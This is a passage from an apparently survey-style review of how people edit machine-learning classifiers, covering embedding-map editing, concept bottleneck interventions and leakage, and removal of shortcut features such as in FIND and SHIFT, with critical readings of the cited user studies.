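1. The program finds the nearest examples with the same label around the point's new position. It combines their hidden values into a target *P*, giving more weight to those closest to the moved example in the full space.
2. It finds the nearest examples with different labels around the old position and combines them in the same way into *N*, a place to avoid.
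3. It adds a penalty of max(‖*m* − *P*‖² − ‖*m* − *N*‖² + δ, 0), where *m* is the moved example's hidden values and δ is a margin.

Suppose δ is 1 and the example's squared distance is 9 from *P* and 4 from *N*. The penalty is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. If training reverses the two distances, the sum becomes 4 − 9 + 1 = −4 and the penalty drops to zero. This loss uses every hidden number, unlike the invented map, which left out *z*. But the program still uses the map to choose which neighbours to look up, so a misleading map can produce a misleading target.

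In the largest of three case studies, six graduate students, all beginners in deep learning, spent 20 minutes editing a head-pose classifier. It had about 400 training images and classified whether a person was facing up, down, left or right. Four of the students noticed that the class with the tightest cluster also had the highest accuracy, and concluded that moving scattered points closer together would help. Another focused on left and right, which the network often confused. After retraining, all six maps showed clear boundaries between the classes, and the models performed better on average than one retrained without edits.

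If the map resembles the user's layout after retraining, Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned the edit. The new loss directly rewards that resemblance, so it shows that the training worked as intended but is little evidence that the user's idea was sound. The improved performance is better evidence, but again the comparison model lacked the extra loss. The interface also drew a line from each selected point towards the cluster of its correct class, so a user could follow the lines and add no information beyond the labels.

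Human knowledge had a larger role in another case study, in which an archaeologist edited a classifier that dated ancient Chinese bronzes. He knew that vessels from the late Shang and early Western Zhou dynasties were easy to confuse, and he arranged examples within each class by features such as shape, a grouping the labels alone did not provide. After retraining, performance improved and the classes lay on the map in chronological order. But the case study involved only one expert and one data set, and it had no automatic layout for comparison, so we don't know how much his expertise added.

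The deep learning researcher who edited a household waste classifier in the remaining case study doubted that two dimensions would be enough for complicated data. Wei and colleagues agree that Isomap cannot fully preserve the relationships between examples, and they plan to try a three-dimensional map.

### How well people read such maps

Neither tool lets the user query the space between the dots. In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) built a map that does, and compared it with a static one. Their 16 participants, who had backgrounds in computer science, studied classifiers but did not edit them, so the experiment tests only how well people read a map.

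The interactive map used a variational autoencoder trained on the same pictures as the classifier. When a user chose an empty spot, the autoencoder generated a picture for it and the classifier labelled that picture. Users could also choose two spots and watch one picture gradually turn into the other. The static map used t-SNE to arrange the existing examples by the classifier's outputs.

The interactive map helped most when participants had to work out how to change a picture so that the classifier would answer differently. Their average score rose from 63% to 90%. The difference was statistically significant, but Vanbrabant and colleagues caution that 16 people are too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The maps also showed different spaces, so the gain may not come entirely from the interaction.

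Scores did not differ significantly between the static and interactive maps when participants had to draw and explain the boundary between two classes. Participants who used the static map second were more confident with it, and the median rating was 5 out of 5, against 4 for the interactive map. The researchers think this was because t-SNE draws cleaner clusters, and they warn that such clusters can make people overconfident. This also matters for HILL and SpaceEditing, because both retrain a model to produce cleaner clusters and then show the user the result.

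Interacting with the map also led some participants to trust the classifier too much where it had no real data. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the classifier in three regions of the map: one with no real data, one where classes overlapped, and one with a single clear class. Nine of the 16 ranked the empty region higher with the interactive map than with the static one. Five of them now ranked it above the region with overlapping classes, and four above the region with a single clear class. The generated pictures in the empty region looked unambiguous and the classifier labelled them confidently, although no real example supported its labels. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend that such maps clearly mark generated pictures and show how far each one is from the nearest real example.

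## Correcting the concepts a classifier has detected

A user of HILL or SpaceEditing has to work out what a position on the map stands for before moving anything. A concept bottleneck model makes this easier because its designers name some of its hidden values before training. Someone who sees that the model has missed a bird's striped chest can switch that concept on and get a new answer at once. The edit applies only to that photograph and doesn't change the model.

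Performance here can mean either how often the model's answer is right after the correction or how often a person is right when they make the final decision with the model's help.

### Two steps with named values between them

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer *y* from an input *x* in two steps:

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The first part, *g*, gives each named concept a score, usually from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The second part, *f*, computes the answer from those scores alone. A person can therefore replace a score and run *f* again without changing the rest of the model.

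Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older design for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They imagine a radiologist using a model that grades knee arthritis. She realises that what the model scored as a bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray, so she changes that score and the model computes a new grade.

Training requires examples with both the right answer and the right value for every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

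- **Independent** training fits *g* to the true concepts and separately fits *f* to predict answers from the true concepts.
- **Sequential** training fits *g* first, then trains *f* on the scores that *g* produces.
- **Joint** training fits both parts at once by minimising the error in the answers plus λ times the error in the concepts.

The choice of training method can affect how well edits work. Independent training fits *f* to true concept values, which are what a correct edit supplies. Sequential and joint training fit *f* to the scores of *g*, so a corrected value may be unlike any input it was trained on. With a small λ, joint training can also make the scores stop matching the concepts they are named after, if that makes the answers more accurate.

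### Corrections that were always right

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. Before any corrections, the concept models graded x-rays about as well as an ordinary network. They misidentified 20% to 24% of the birds, while an ordinary network misidentified 17.5%.

The researchers then replaced predicted concepts with true ones. On the x-rays, where grades ran from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after several corrections. The program randomly chose which bird concepts to correct, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the photograph.

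Independent training gave the best results on the x-rays when the program replaced all ten concepts, but slightly worse results than the other schemes when it replaced none. One jointly trained model with a small λ became slightly less accurate when it received the true values of the concepts, because its scores had not stayed close enough to the concepts they were named after.

A program, rather than a person, made these corrections by looking up the true values, so every correction was right. The bird test was especially favourable because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept values by majority vote. They call the bird results optimistic for this reason, and say that only careful human studies could show whether a radiologist and a model do better together than either does alone.

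In later simulations, correcting concepts helped much less when the corrector made mistakes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, with a known rule linking body parts to type. Using the concepts from that rule, a standard concept bottleneck model classified 84.5% of robots correctly. Perfect corrections raised this to 92.0%. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised it only to 86.0%.

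A language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered the classifier's accuracy slightly, to 83.6%. Most of its mistakes concerned whether the robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the correctors' effects on accuracy swapped too. An editor's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how useful the edits will be, because the editor has to be right about the concepts that the model being corrected gets wrong.

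### Twelve dermatology specialists and 104 blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked people to make the corrections themselves. In their first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model suggested a diagnosis and scored 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Moving a concept's slider updated the model's diagnosis. Half the participants also saw maps of the image areas that influenced each concept score.

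Seven of the 12 people used the sliders. They made 93 edits on 32 of the 120 photographs, and two of them made almost 60 of the edits. Although 44 edits switched a concept between present and absent, only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model was not very sensitive to the concepts that people chose to change.

Participants who edited the detected concepts diagnosed 55 of 70 photographs correctly (78.6%), and those who did not edit them diagnosed 39 of 50 correctly (78.0%). One more correct diagnosis in the second group would have reversed the order. Both groups did better than the model, which was right about 70% of these photographs. But all the participants worked with the model, so we can't tell whether it helped them.

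Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis 82% of the time on photographs they did not edit and 66% of the time on those they did. The second figure is closer to the model's true accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helps people trust the model to the right degree, but participants may simply have edited the photographs on which they already doubted it.

The edits also did not raise users' overall agreement with the model, which was still 66% for its final diagnosis. The paper's discussion reports a rise of almost 13 points after editing, but that figure appears to count a match with any diagnosis the model displayed, before or after the edits, which gives an editor more chances to agree.

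The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack. Each played one game alone and 14 with a model that detected facts about the cards, such as the player's total, and suggested a move. Half the participants had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The others had one that did so only 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on a deck whose aces and sevens looked different.

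Of the 52 people who could edit, 23 did, making 243 edits, about two-thirds of them on the less accurate model. Participants agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they edited and 77% of those where they didn't, again counting a match with any of its suggestions. A stricter comparison uses only the edited moves, where agreement rose from 77% (46 of 60) with the original suggestion to 83% (50 of 60) with the final one.

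Editing was not associated with a significant gain in accuracy. People who edited chose the best move about 84.7% of the time, and everyone else about 83.3%. The paper's results table reverses these two figures, but the editors' average cannot be 83.3%, because all four subgroups of editors in the same table averaged at least 83.4%.

Seeing the concepts had a clearer benefit than changing them. People who saw the concepts but had no sliders did significantly better than people who saw only the suggested move. Their accuracy was 91% against 85% with the better model, and 81% against 78% with the worse one.

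The researchers repeated the 2020 test with these human edits in place of automatic ones. Participants often made the concept values more accurate, but the models' answers mostly did not improve and sometimes got worse. The exception was the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think people and models may rely on different concepts to reach the same decision.

Many of the edits were probably not meant as corrections, though. The researchers counted an edit as an error correction only if the person changed the concept once and moved it close to 0 or 1. By that measure, about half the dermatology edits and two-thirds of the blackjack edits were not corrections, and people often made them to find out what a concept did. Experimenting this way can teach someone to predict the effect of an edit, even if the model ends up with a worse answer. Participants made fewer edits as the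 studies went on, which fits this explanation, but the novelty may also have worn off.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger studies with 705 participants in all. They criticized the earlier work for its small groups, for having no group that worked unaided throughout, and for using continuous sliders for yes-or-no concepts.

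In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, including "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people identified the sparrow in each photograph as one of two species, using six visible features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of help.

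| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The researchers chose the items so that the model labeled eight of each person's ten items correctly. Anyone who always accepted its label would therefore have scored 80%, only three points below the groups with editable concepts.

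With the emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another overall. Seeing the concepts seemed to help people when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

With the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label. Random assignment makes these comparisons fair, but they provide no clear evidence that being able to edit concepts helps more than just seeing them.

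People changed the model's wrong concepts more often than its right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. In the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. For the sparrows, where the concepts were easier to check, they changed 33% and 5%.

The strongest result in favour of editing comes from comparing individual judgments. Participants identified a sparrow correctly 88% of the time when they edited at least one of its concepts and 79% of the time when they edited none, a significant difference. For the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

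About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Excluding them raises accuracy in the editable sparrow group from 83% to 86%, just enough to make it significantly higher than the label-only group's.

This comparison is weaker than the random one because people chose whether to edit. Those who did may have been more motivated or looked at the birds more closely. The reported averages imply that the 30 people who never edited were correct about 77% of the time. The label-only group presumably included similar people, and the comparison still counts them.

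Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection problem but doubt that it explains the whole result. They point out that excluding non-editors from the email study produced no similar improvement, although the same self-selection could have occurred there. The argument is reasonable, but close attention may help more when the relevant features are plainly visible in a photograph.

Self-selection also affects the comparison of individual judgments. The analysis adjusted for participants' ability and items' difficulty, but it could not adjust for how carefully someone looked at a particular bird. A future study could randomly switch editing on or off for each item, which would separate the effect of having the option from the effect of who chooses to use it.

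Editing may also have made people think less of the model. In both studies, participants who edited gave the system a lower rating than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. This was one of eight questions about trust, and overall trust did not differ significantly. The lower rating could be reasonable, since people who check a model's concepts see mistakes that the label alone does not show.

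### When a true correction produces a wrong answer

Some corrections fail even though the person is right, usually because of leakage. Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries more information than the concept's name suggests.

Suppose two species, A and B, both have striped chests. The model tends to score the stripes at 0.55 in photographs of A and 0.95 in photographs of B, perhaps because B's stripes are bolder. Both scores are above 0.5, so the screen shows "striped chest: present" for both. But *f* has learned from these scores to predict B whenever the score is above 0.75, and this works well.

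Now the model receives a photograph of A in poor light and scores the stripes at 0.45. The screen lists the stripes as absent, but the model correctly answers A. A user who can see the stripes corrects their score to 1. Because this is above 0.75, the model changes its answer to B, which is wrong.

In this example, the true concept provides no information about which of the two species is in the picture, because both have stripes. If the species are equally common, the score provides a full bit, enough to tell them apart. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this form, task leakage, by the inequality

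*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* is the model's value for it, and *Y* is the right answer. The function *I*, called mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept's value can also leak information about a different concept, such as the shape of the beak.

Skirzyński and colleagues found this kind of harm in their robots. When they used another AI model to label the training concepts, the standard concept bottleneck model was 71.9% accurate. Corrections that always matched the reference labels lowered its accuracy to 53.6%, close to chance for a choice between two types.

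To find out why, they rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1. Rounding switched no concept between present and absent, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on differences such as that between 0.55 and 0.95, which rounding erases. With the concepts from the true rule, however, true corrections helped more than rounding did.

High accuracy does not rule out the problem. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that a model with enough concepts can answer accurately even when the weights that compute its concept scores are random. The names on the screen would then have no connection with the scores they label, but the last step can make up for the mixing, as with the rotated bird classifier.

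### The dispute over whether leakage is a fault

Most researchers have treated leakage as a defect. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that users cannot read a leaky score as the probability that the concept is present. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) offer two measures of leakage, one for each of its two forms, and guidelines for reducing it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats leakage as a threat to both understanding and correcting a model.

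One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before *f* receives it. In the invented example, correcting the stripes score could then no longer push it too high and change the prediction from A to B. But the score could also no longer distinguish the two species, so if the model had no other useful concept, its predictions between them would be no better than guesses.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage because limiting it can make a model less accurate. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, because people can't foresee and label everything a task requires. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will make avoidable mistakes unless information about scales reaches *f* another way. On the bird photographs, models trained in ways that limit leakage lost more accuracy when the list of concepts was shorter.

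He also answers the complaint that leakage makes a model's reasoning impossible to follow. He argues that if an important concept is missing, the listed concepts cannot fully explain the prediction, whether or not the model leaks. He accepts that leakage may make a model more likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, but regards that as a general problem with neural networks.

He calls leakage benign if the model scores concepts accurately, answers accurately and still improves when people supply true concepts. To encourage benign leakage, he recommends training the model on a version of each example in which every listed concept has its true value. The model then has to learn to combine correct concepts with the leaked information. In the invented example, it would need to store the difference between A and B where correcting the stripes would not overwrite it.

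By October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga had co-written a paper that exposes a gap in this proposal. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measure the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as

η(*S*) = *R*(*S*) − *R*(∅)

where *R*(*S*) is the average error after correcting those concepts and *R*(∅) is the average error with no corrections. A positive result means that true corrections make the model worse on average.

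Verghese and colleagues studied models with extra, unnamed values alongside the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga had argued that leakage is benign if these values hold all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in its own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as anyone likes, and correcting its concepts to their true values can still raise the average error by any amount.

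An unnamed value can cause a correct edit to produce a wrong answer. Suppose a model classifies birds as species A or B, stripes usually indicate B, and the unnamed value indicates whether the right answer agrees with the stripe score or contradicts it. The model wrongly scores the stripes as absent, which suggests A, but the unnamed value indicates a contradiction, so the model correctly answers B. A user then marks the stripes as present, which suggests B. The unnamed value still indicates a contradiction, so the model switches to A.

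Verghese and colleagues are most concerned about partial corrections, in which the user fixes some errors and leaves others. If two errors cancel out, fixing only one can make a right answer wrong. Suppose a classifier adds its scores for a striped chest and a warm-coloured chest, and answers species B if the total is above 1.5 and species A otherwise. A bird of species A has stripes but no warm colour, but the model has scored stripes 0 and warm colour 1. The total is 1, so the answer is right. Correcting only the stripes score raises the total to 2 and makes the answer wrong. Correcting the colour score as well brings the total back to 1, and the answer is right again.

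Their definition of harm concerns the average over many cases, so one such bird would not count. But we should expect real users to make only partial corrections, since they left most of the wrong concepts uncorrected even in the sparrow study, which had six simple features. They would probably review a model with a hundred concepts even less thoroughly.

In experiments, training on fully corrected examples reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. The researchers therefore added a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increased the error. Using both methods made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, and the models remained accurate.

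Leakage can make up for missing concepts, but it can also make a truthful correction harmful, so a model's accuracy before editing is not enough to determine whether its leakage is benign. The new training method is promising, but its corrections came from true labels, so it might not give the same protection to people who make mistakes or who change a concept just to see what happens.

### Remembering corrections and editing unnamed values

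When a correction applies to only one input, the user may have to fix the same mistake again on the next similar input. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving the model a memory of past corrections. Each entry stores a correction and the hidden values of the input that prompted it. For each new input, the program finds the closest stored mistake and automatically applies the same correction if the distance is below a chosen threshold.

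On altered versions of the bird photographs, adding the memory raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. Most of the gain came from a small group of photographs that the memory matched to past mistakes. The original model classified only 5% of those correctly, compared with 89% for the version with the memory. Retraining the model on the corrected examples gave higher overall accuracy, 74.7%, but takes more computation. On an unbalanced set of handwritten digits, the memory was more accurate than retraining (94.0% against 91.8%).

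Steinmann and colleagues simulated the human corrections with true concept values. The memory reapplies a correction made on one case to later inputs, but only similar ones, and it does not permanently delete the concept. Because it reuses corrections, it would also repeat a person's mistakes, and if the similarity threshold were too loose, it would apply a good correction to inputs where that correction is wrong.

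Most neural networks have no layer of named concepts to correct. An editor can use a probe instead, as Tucker and colleagues did with their image classifier and simulated cars. But concepts can be harder to recover this way. Koh and colleagues found that probes trained on an ordinary bird classifier got about 9% of concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for concept bottleneck models.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show an editor how to change one concept without disturbing others, and it may miss other copies of the same information. Tucker and colleagues tried to make missed copies less likely with dropout, which removes a random selection of the representation's values from the probe's input at each training step. A probe trained this way can't depend on a single copy, so an edit guided by it is more likely to change every copy.

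Dropout raised the image classifier's accuracy after editing by about one percentage point when the researchers used their simplest probes and the longest series of small edits. It made no significant difference in most of the settings they tried in the traffic simulation.

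## Removing features a person judges irrelevant

If many of a classifier's mistakes have the same cause, a person may be able to remove that cause instead of correcting the mistakes one at a time. A common cause is a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers on the training data but not elsewhere. If every training photograph of a keyboard also contains a cat, a classifier can do well in training by detecting cats, but it may then miss keyboards in photographs without cats.

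Researchers have tried much the same remedy on images and text. A person looks at a summary of each feature, such as a concept's name, a cloud of phrases or the inputs that activate it most strongly, and switches off the features they judge irrelevant to the answer. Researchers may then train the model further so that it learns to use the remaining features. The edit is lasting, and researchers mostly measure performance as accuracy on inputs where the shortcut no longer works.

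### What switching off a concept does to the score

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "keyboard" as

score = *keys* + 2*cat*

and a concept's value is negative when the picture shows less of it than usual. A keyboard on an empty desk has *keys* = 1 and *cat* = −0.5, so its score is 0. If "bird" scores 0.8, the classifier answers "bird". Setting the weight on *cat* to 0 raises the keyboard score to 1 and corrects the answer.

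The same deletion lowers the score of a keyboard with a cat on it (*keys* = 1, *cat* = 1) from 3 to 1. To make up for such losses, an editor can scale up the remaining weights until they add up to the original total. Here, the weight on *keys* would rise from 1 to 3.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested two edits on ten shortcuts they already knew about. Deleting the misleading concept raised accuracy on new photographs from 65.6% to 68.6%. Deleting it and scaling up the other weights raised accuracy to 75.0%.

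The method turns a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. For each concept, it finds a direction in the network's representation, using example pictures or just the concept's name. It then fits a simple last layer that computes the answer from those concepts. Anyone who can read the concept names can edit that layer.

### Thirty people and nine planted shortcuts

In the user study, 30 volunteers who worked on machine learning edited nine such models. Each model sorted photographs into five classes, and the researchers had planted a shortcut in one of the classes. In one model, for example, every training photograph of a keyboard also showed a cat, and in another, every training photograph of a car also showed snow. The test photographs of the affected class did not contain the planted feature.

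Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They did not know what the shortcut was, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine models. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per model in about 34 seconds.

The researchers compared these choices with three alternatives. Random removal deleted the same number of the ten concepts at random. Greedy removal repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal raised test accuracy most. Fine-tuning trained the model further on photographs like those in the test. Greedy removal and fine-tuning therefore used information that the participants did not have.

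| Edit | Affected class | Other four classes | All five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 84.8% | 80.3% |
| Random removal | 60.4% | 84.7% | 79.9% |
| Removal by participants | 71.9% | 84.8% | 82.2% |
| Greedy removal | 74.0% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 79.3% | 79.9% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues emphasise the affected class, where participants' edits raised accuracy about half as much as fine-tuning and just over 80% as much as greedy removal. Each class had 50 test photographs, so the results for the other four classes can be calculated from the published averages. The participants' edits barely lowered accuracy on those classes, whereas fine-tuning lowered it by more than five points. Across all five classes, accuracy was higher after the participants' edits than after fine-tuning.

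This is stronger evidence for human judgment than the HILL study offers. Random removal, a control edit of the same size, made the models slightly worse. Participants also never saw the score while editing, so they could not just keep whichever edits raised it.

All 30 people in the study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved accuracy on the affected class on average across the nine models, and 26 improved it in at least six. But only eight improved it in all nine, so most people made at least one edit that did not help. The gains also varied between models. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, while accuracy on televisions, which had always appeared with fireplaces in training, rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. Greedy removal reached only 48.3% on televisions, so better choices among the ten concepts would probably not have helped much.

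The study made the shortcuts fairly easy to find, though. Participants knew which class to work on, and the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed completely unrelated to it. Someone checking a real model would not know which class had a shortcut, or whether any did. The study did not test what happens when people edit a class that has no shortcut.

### Word clouds, and features that mix two things

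A concept name makes a feature easy to judge, but most features have no name. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had already asked people to judge unnamed features in text classifiers. Each classifier had 30 features that responded to phrases of two to four words. The program drew a word cloud for each feature from the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for stronger responses.

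Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk said which class, if any, each cloud suggested. In the main experiments, the researchers disabled a feature if the majority's answer did not match the class the feature supported. To do this, they set all the weights connecting that feature to the output to 0, then retrained only the last layer on the original data.

A preliminary experiment tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. The researchers ranked the features by the workers' ratings and disabled the top, middle or bottom ten. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On restaurant reviews, the original classifier scored 0.732. Disabling the top ten features lowered the score to 0.676, disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.710, and disabling the bottom ten raised it to 0.743. The ratings therefore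 predicted which features mattered to the classifier.

On product reviews, however, disabling the ten features that people considered least relevant lowered the score slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821, so those features still contained some useful information.

The method also worked poorly on another type of network, which reads a text word by word. On restaurant reviews, disabling the middle ten features hurt that network more than disabling the top ten, and disabling any 20 of the 30 lowered the score by less than 0.04. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds did not represent these features accurately, and conclude that the features held a lot of redundant information. Deleting one copy of that information may therefore change little, as with the duplicated information in the traffic simulation.

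In the next experiment, on gender bias, one classifier decided whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and it often got female surgeons and male nurses wrong. The researchers measured the bias by adding up how far the error rates for texts mentioning men and texts mentioning women each were from the overall rate, separately for false positives and false negatives. Disabling about 11 of the 30 features, as the workers advised, reduced this sum from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. The F1 score fell from 0.950 to 0.934.

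The same procedure made a second classifier, which detected abusive language, more biased. Its training data had led it to label harmless texts about women as abusive. Removing 12 features based on the workers' choices increased the gap in false positives from 0.232 to 0.303.

Many of the remaining features responded to both gender and abuse, as in the phrase "these girls are terrible". Workers kept these features because they reasonably judged them relevant to abuse. Retraining without the removed features may have given these mixed ones more weight, which would explain the rise, but the researchers did not test this.

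One annotator then applied a stricter rule, disabling every feature whose main phrases contained gendered words, even if they also concerned abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features and reduced the false positive gap to 0.205, below its original level, but it also lowered the F1 score from 0.783 to 0.743. The editor can only keep or disable a mixed feature as a whole, including both its useful part and the shortcut.

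Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on where people will use the model. Another classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly by recognising the names of people who often wrote in one of the two newsgroups. These names were no help in classifying web pages about the same subjects. Disabling about 14 features lowered the classifier's F1 score on posts from the same newsgroups from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it on the web pages from 0.731 to 0.799.

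### Splitting the features before judging them

If mixed features are the problem, an editor could split them into more specific ones before deciding what to delete. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with sparse autoencoders in a procedure called SHIFT. They used biographies from the same collection as those of the surgeons and nurses, but chose a training set in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

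The classifier took its input from Pythia-70M, a small language model. To find the features that mattered, Marks and colleagues estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each one to 0. If the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of a feature, and the feature has a value of 2, setting it to 0 should raise the loss by about 0.6. Because this rate can change along the way, they averaged it over ten points between the feature's actual value and 0.

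This left 67 features to inspect. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it made more or less likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column in the table shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means the answers were unrelated to gender. The last column shows its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

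| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features produced most of the improvement, and retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The researchers also used gender labels to automatically select and delete the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. This matched the human selection's accuracy on profession but reached only 62.9% on the worst group. Human judgment therefore did at least as well without gender labels.

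Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a shortcut without knowing beforehand what it is. But they themselves judged which features were irrelevant, after setting up the gender shortcut, so the experiment does not show that someone unaware of it would have made the same choices. They also do not list removing 55 random features among their comparisons, although deleting any 55 of the 67 would change the classifier a great deal.

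Their results bear on *FIND* because they tried the same procedure on the model's individual neurons. They could interpret almost none of them, so they gave up on having people choose. Even choosing 55 neurons automatically, using gender labels, gave only 75.5% on profession. This does not contradict *FIND*'s results, because *FIND* used much smaller classifiers of a different type, but it suggests that having people judge raw hidden units may not work in language models.

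Later work has mostly reused SHIFT with the person taken out. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns it into a score for comparing autoencoders:

*S* = (*A*_abl − *A*_base) / (*A*_oracle − *A*_base)

Here *A*_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, *A*_abl its accuracy after removal, and *A*_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means removal closed the whole gap. By this measure, the original human choices score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, before retraining. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT to test combinations of autoencoders.

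*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaces human judgment with an automatic search over 1 to 200 features. Its figures for SHIFT with an ordinary autoencoder (88.5%, 54.0% and 76.0%) are identical to those in the original paper, so they may be copied and not an independent confirmation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still has a person pick out the features related to gender, and reports that its method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. These papers support the idea that deleting features can reduce a known bias, but they provide little evidence about how well people find an unknown one.

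### When the shortcut survives the removal

Retraining worked well for Marks and colleagues even though they reused the same biased biographies, probably because the deletions had left little information about gender for the classifier to relearn. A shortcut is harder to remove when it has many substitutes.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes two ways removal alone can fail. First, the remaining concepts may partly encode what the person removed. In the keyboard example, suppose the classifier also gives a weight of 2 to *fur*, whose value is −0.5 when there is no cat. After the editor deletes *cat*, the keyboard on the empty desk scores 1 − 1 = 0, still below "bird". Second, the model may have relied so heavily on the shortcut that it learned little else. If its weight on *keys* were only 0.1, deleting both *cat* and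 *fur* would leave a score of 0.1, which is also too low to beat "bird".

Six graduate students in computer science removed concepts from models trained on two data sets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear against a matching background of water or land. The other data set contains cats and dogs, and a model can use the indoor or outdoor scene as a shortcut. PIP-Net models displayed their concepts as patches cut from training images, while post-hoc concept bottleneck models displayed names such as "beach" and "hooked seabird beak".

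The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. CBDebug is the retraining method that Enouen and Galhotra propose.

| Treatment | Patches, birds | Patches, cats and dogs | Names, birds | Names, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
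| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped the patch models a little but badly hurt the models with named concepts. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because the named-concept models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 patches, so they had fewer features left to use.

The result seems to conflict with the 2022 study, where removal helped the same type of model. But participants in that study removed concepts from only one of five classes, while the students removed them from the whole model. In Waterbirds, the shortcut also affected both classes, so deleting the backgrounds removed evidence the model had used for every answer.

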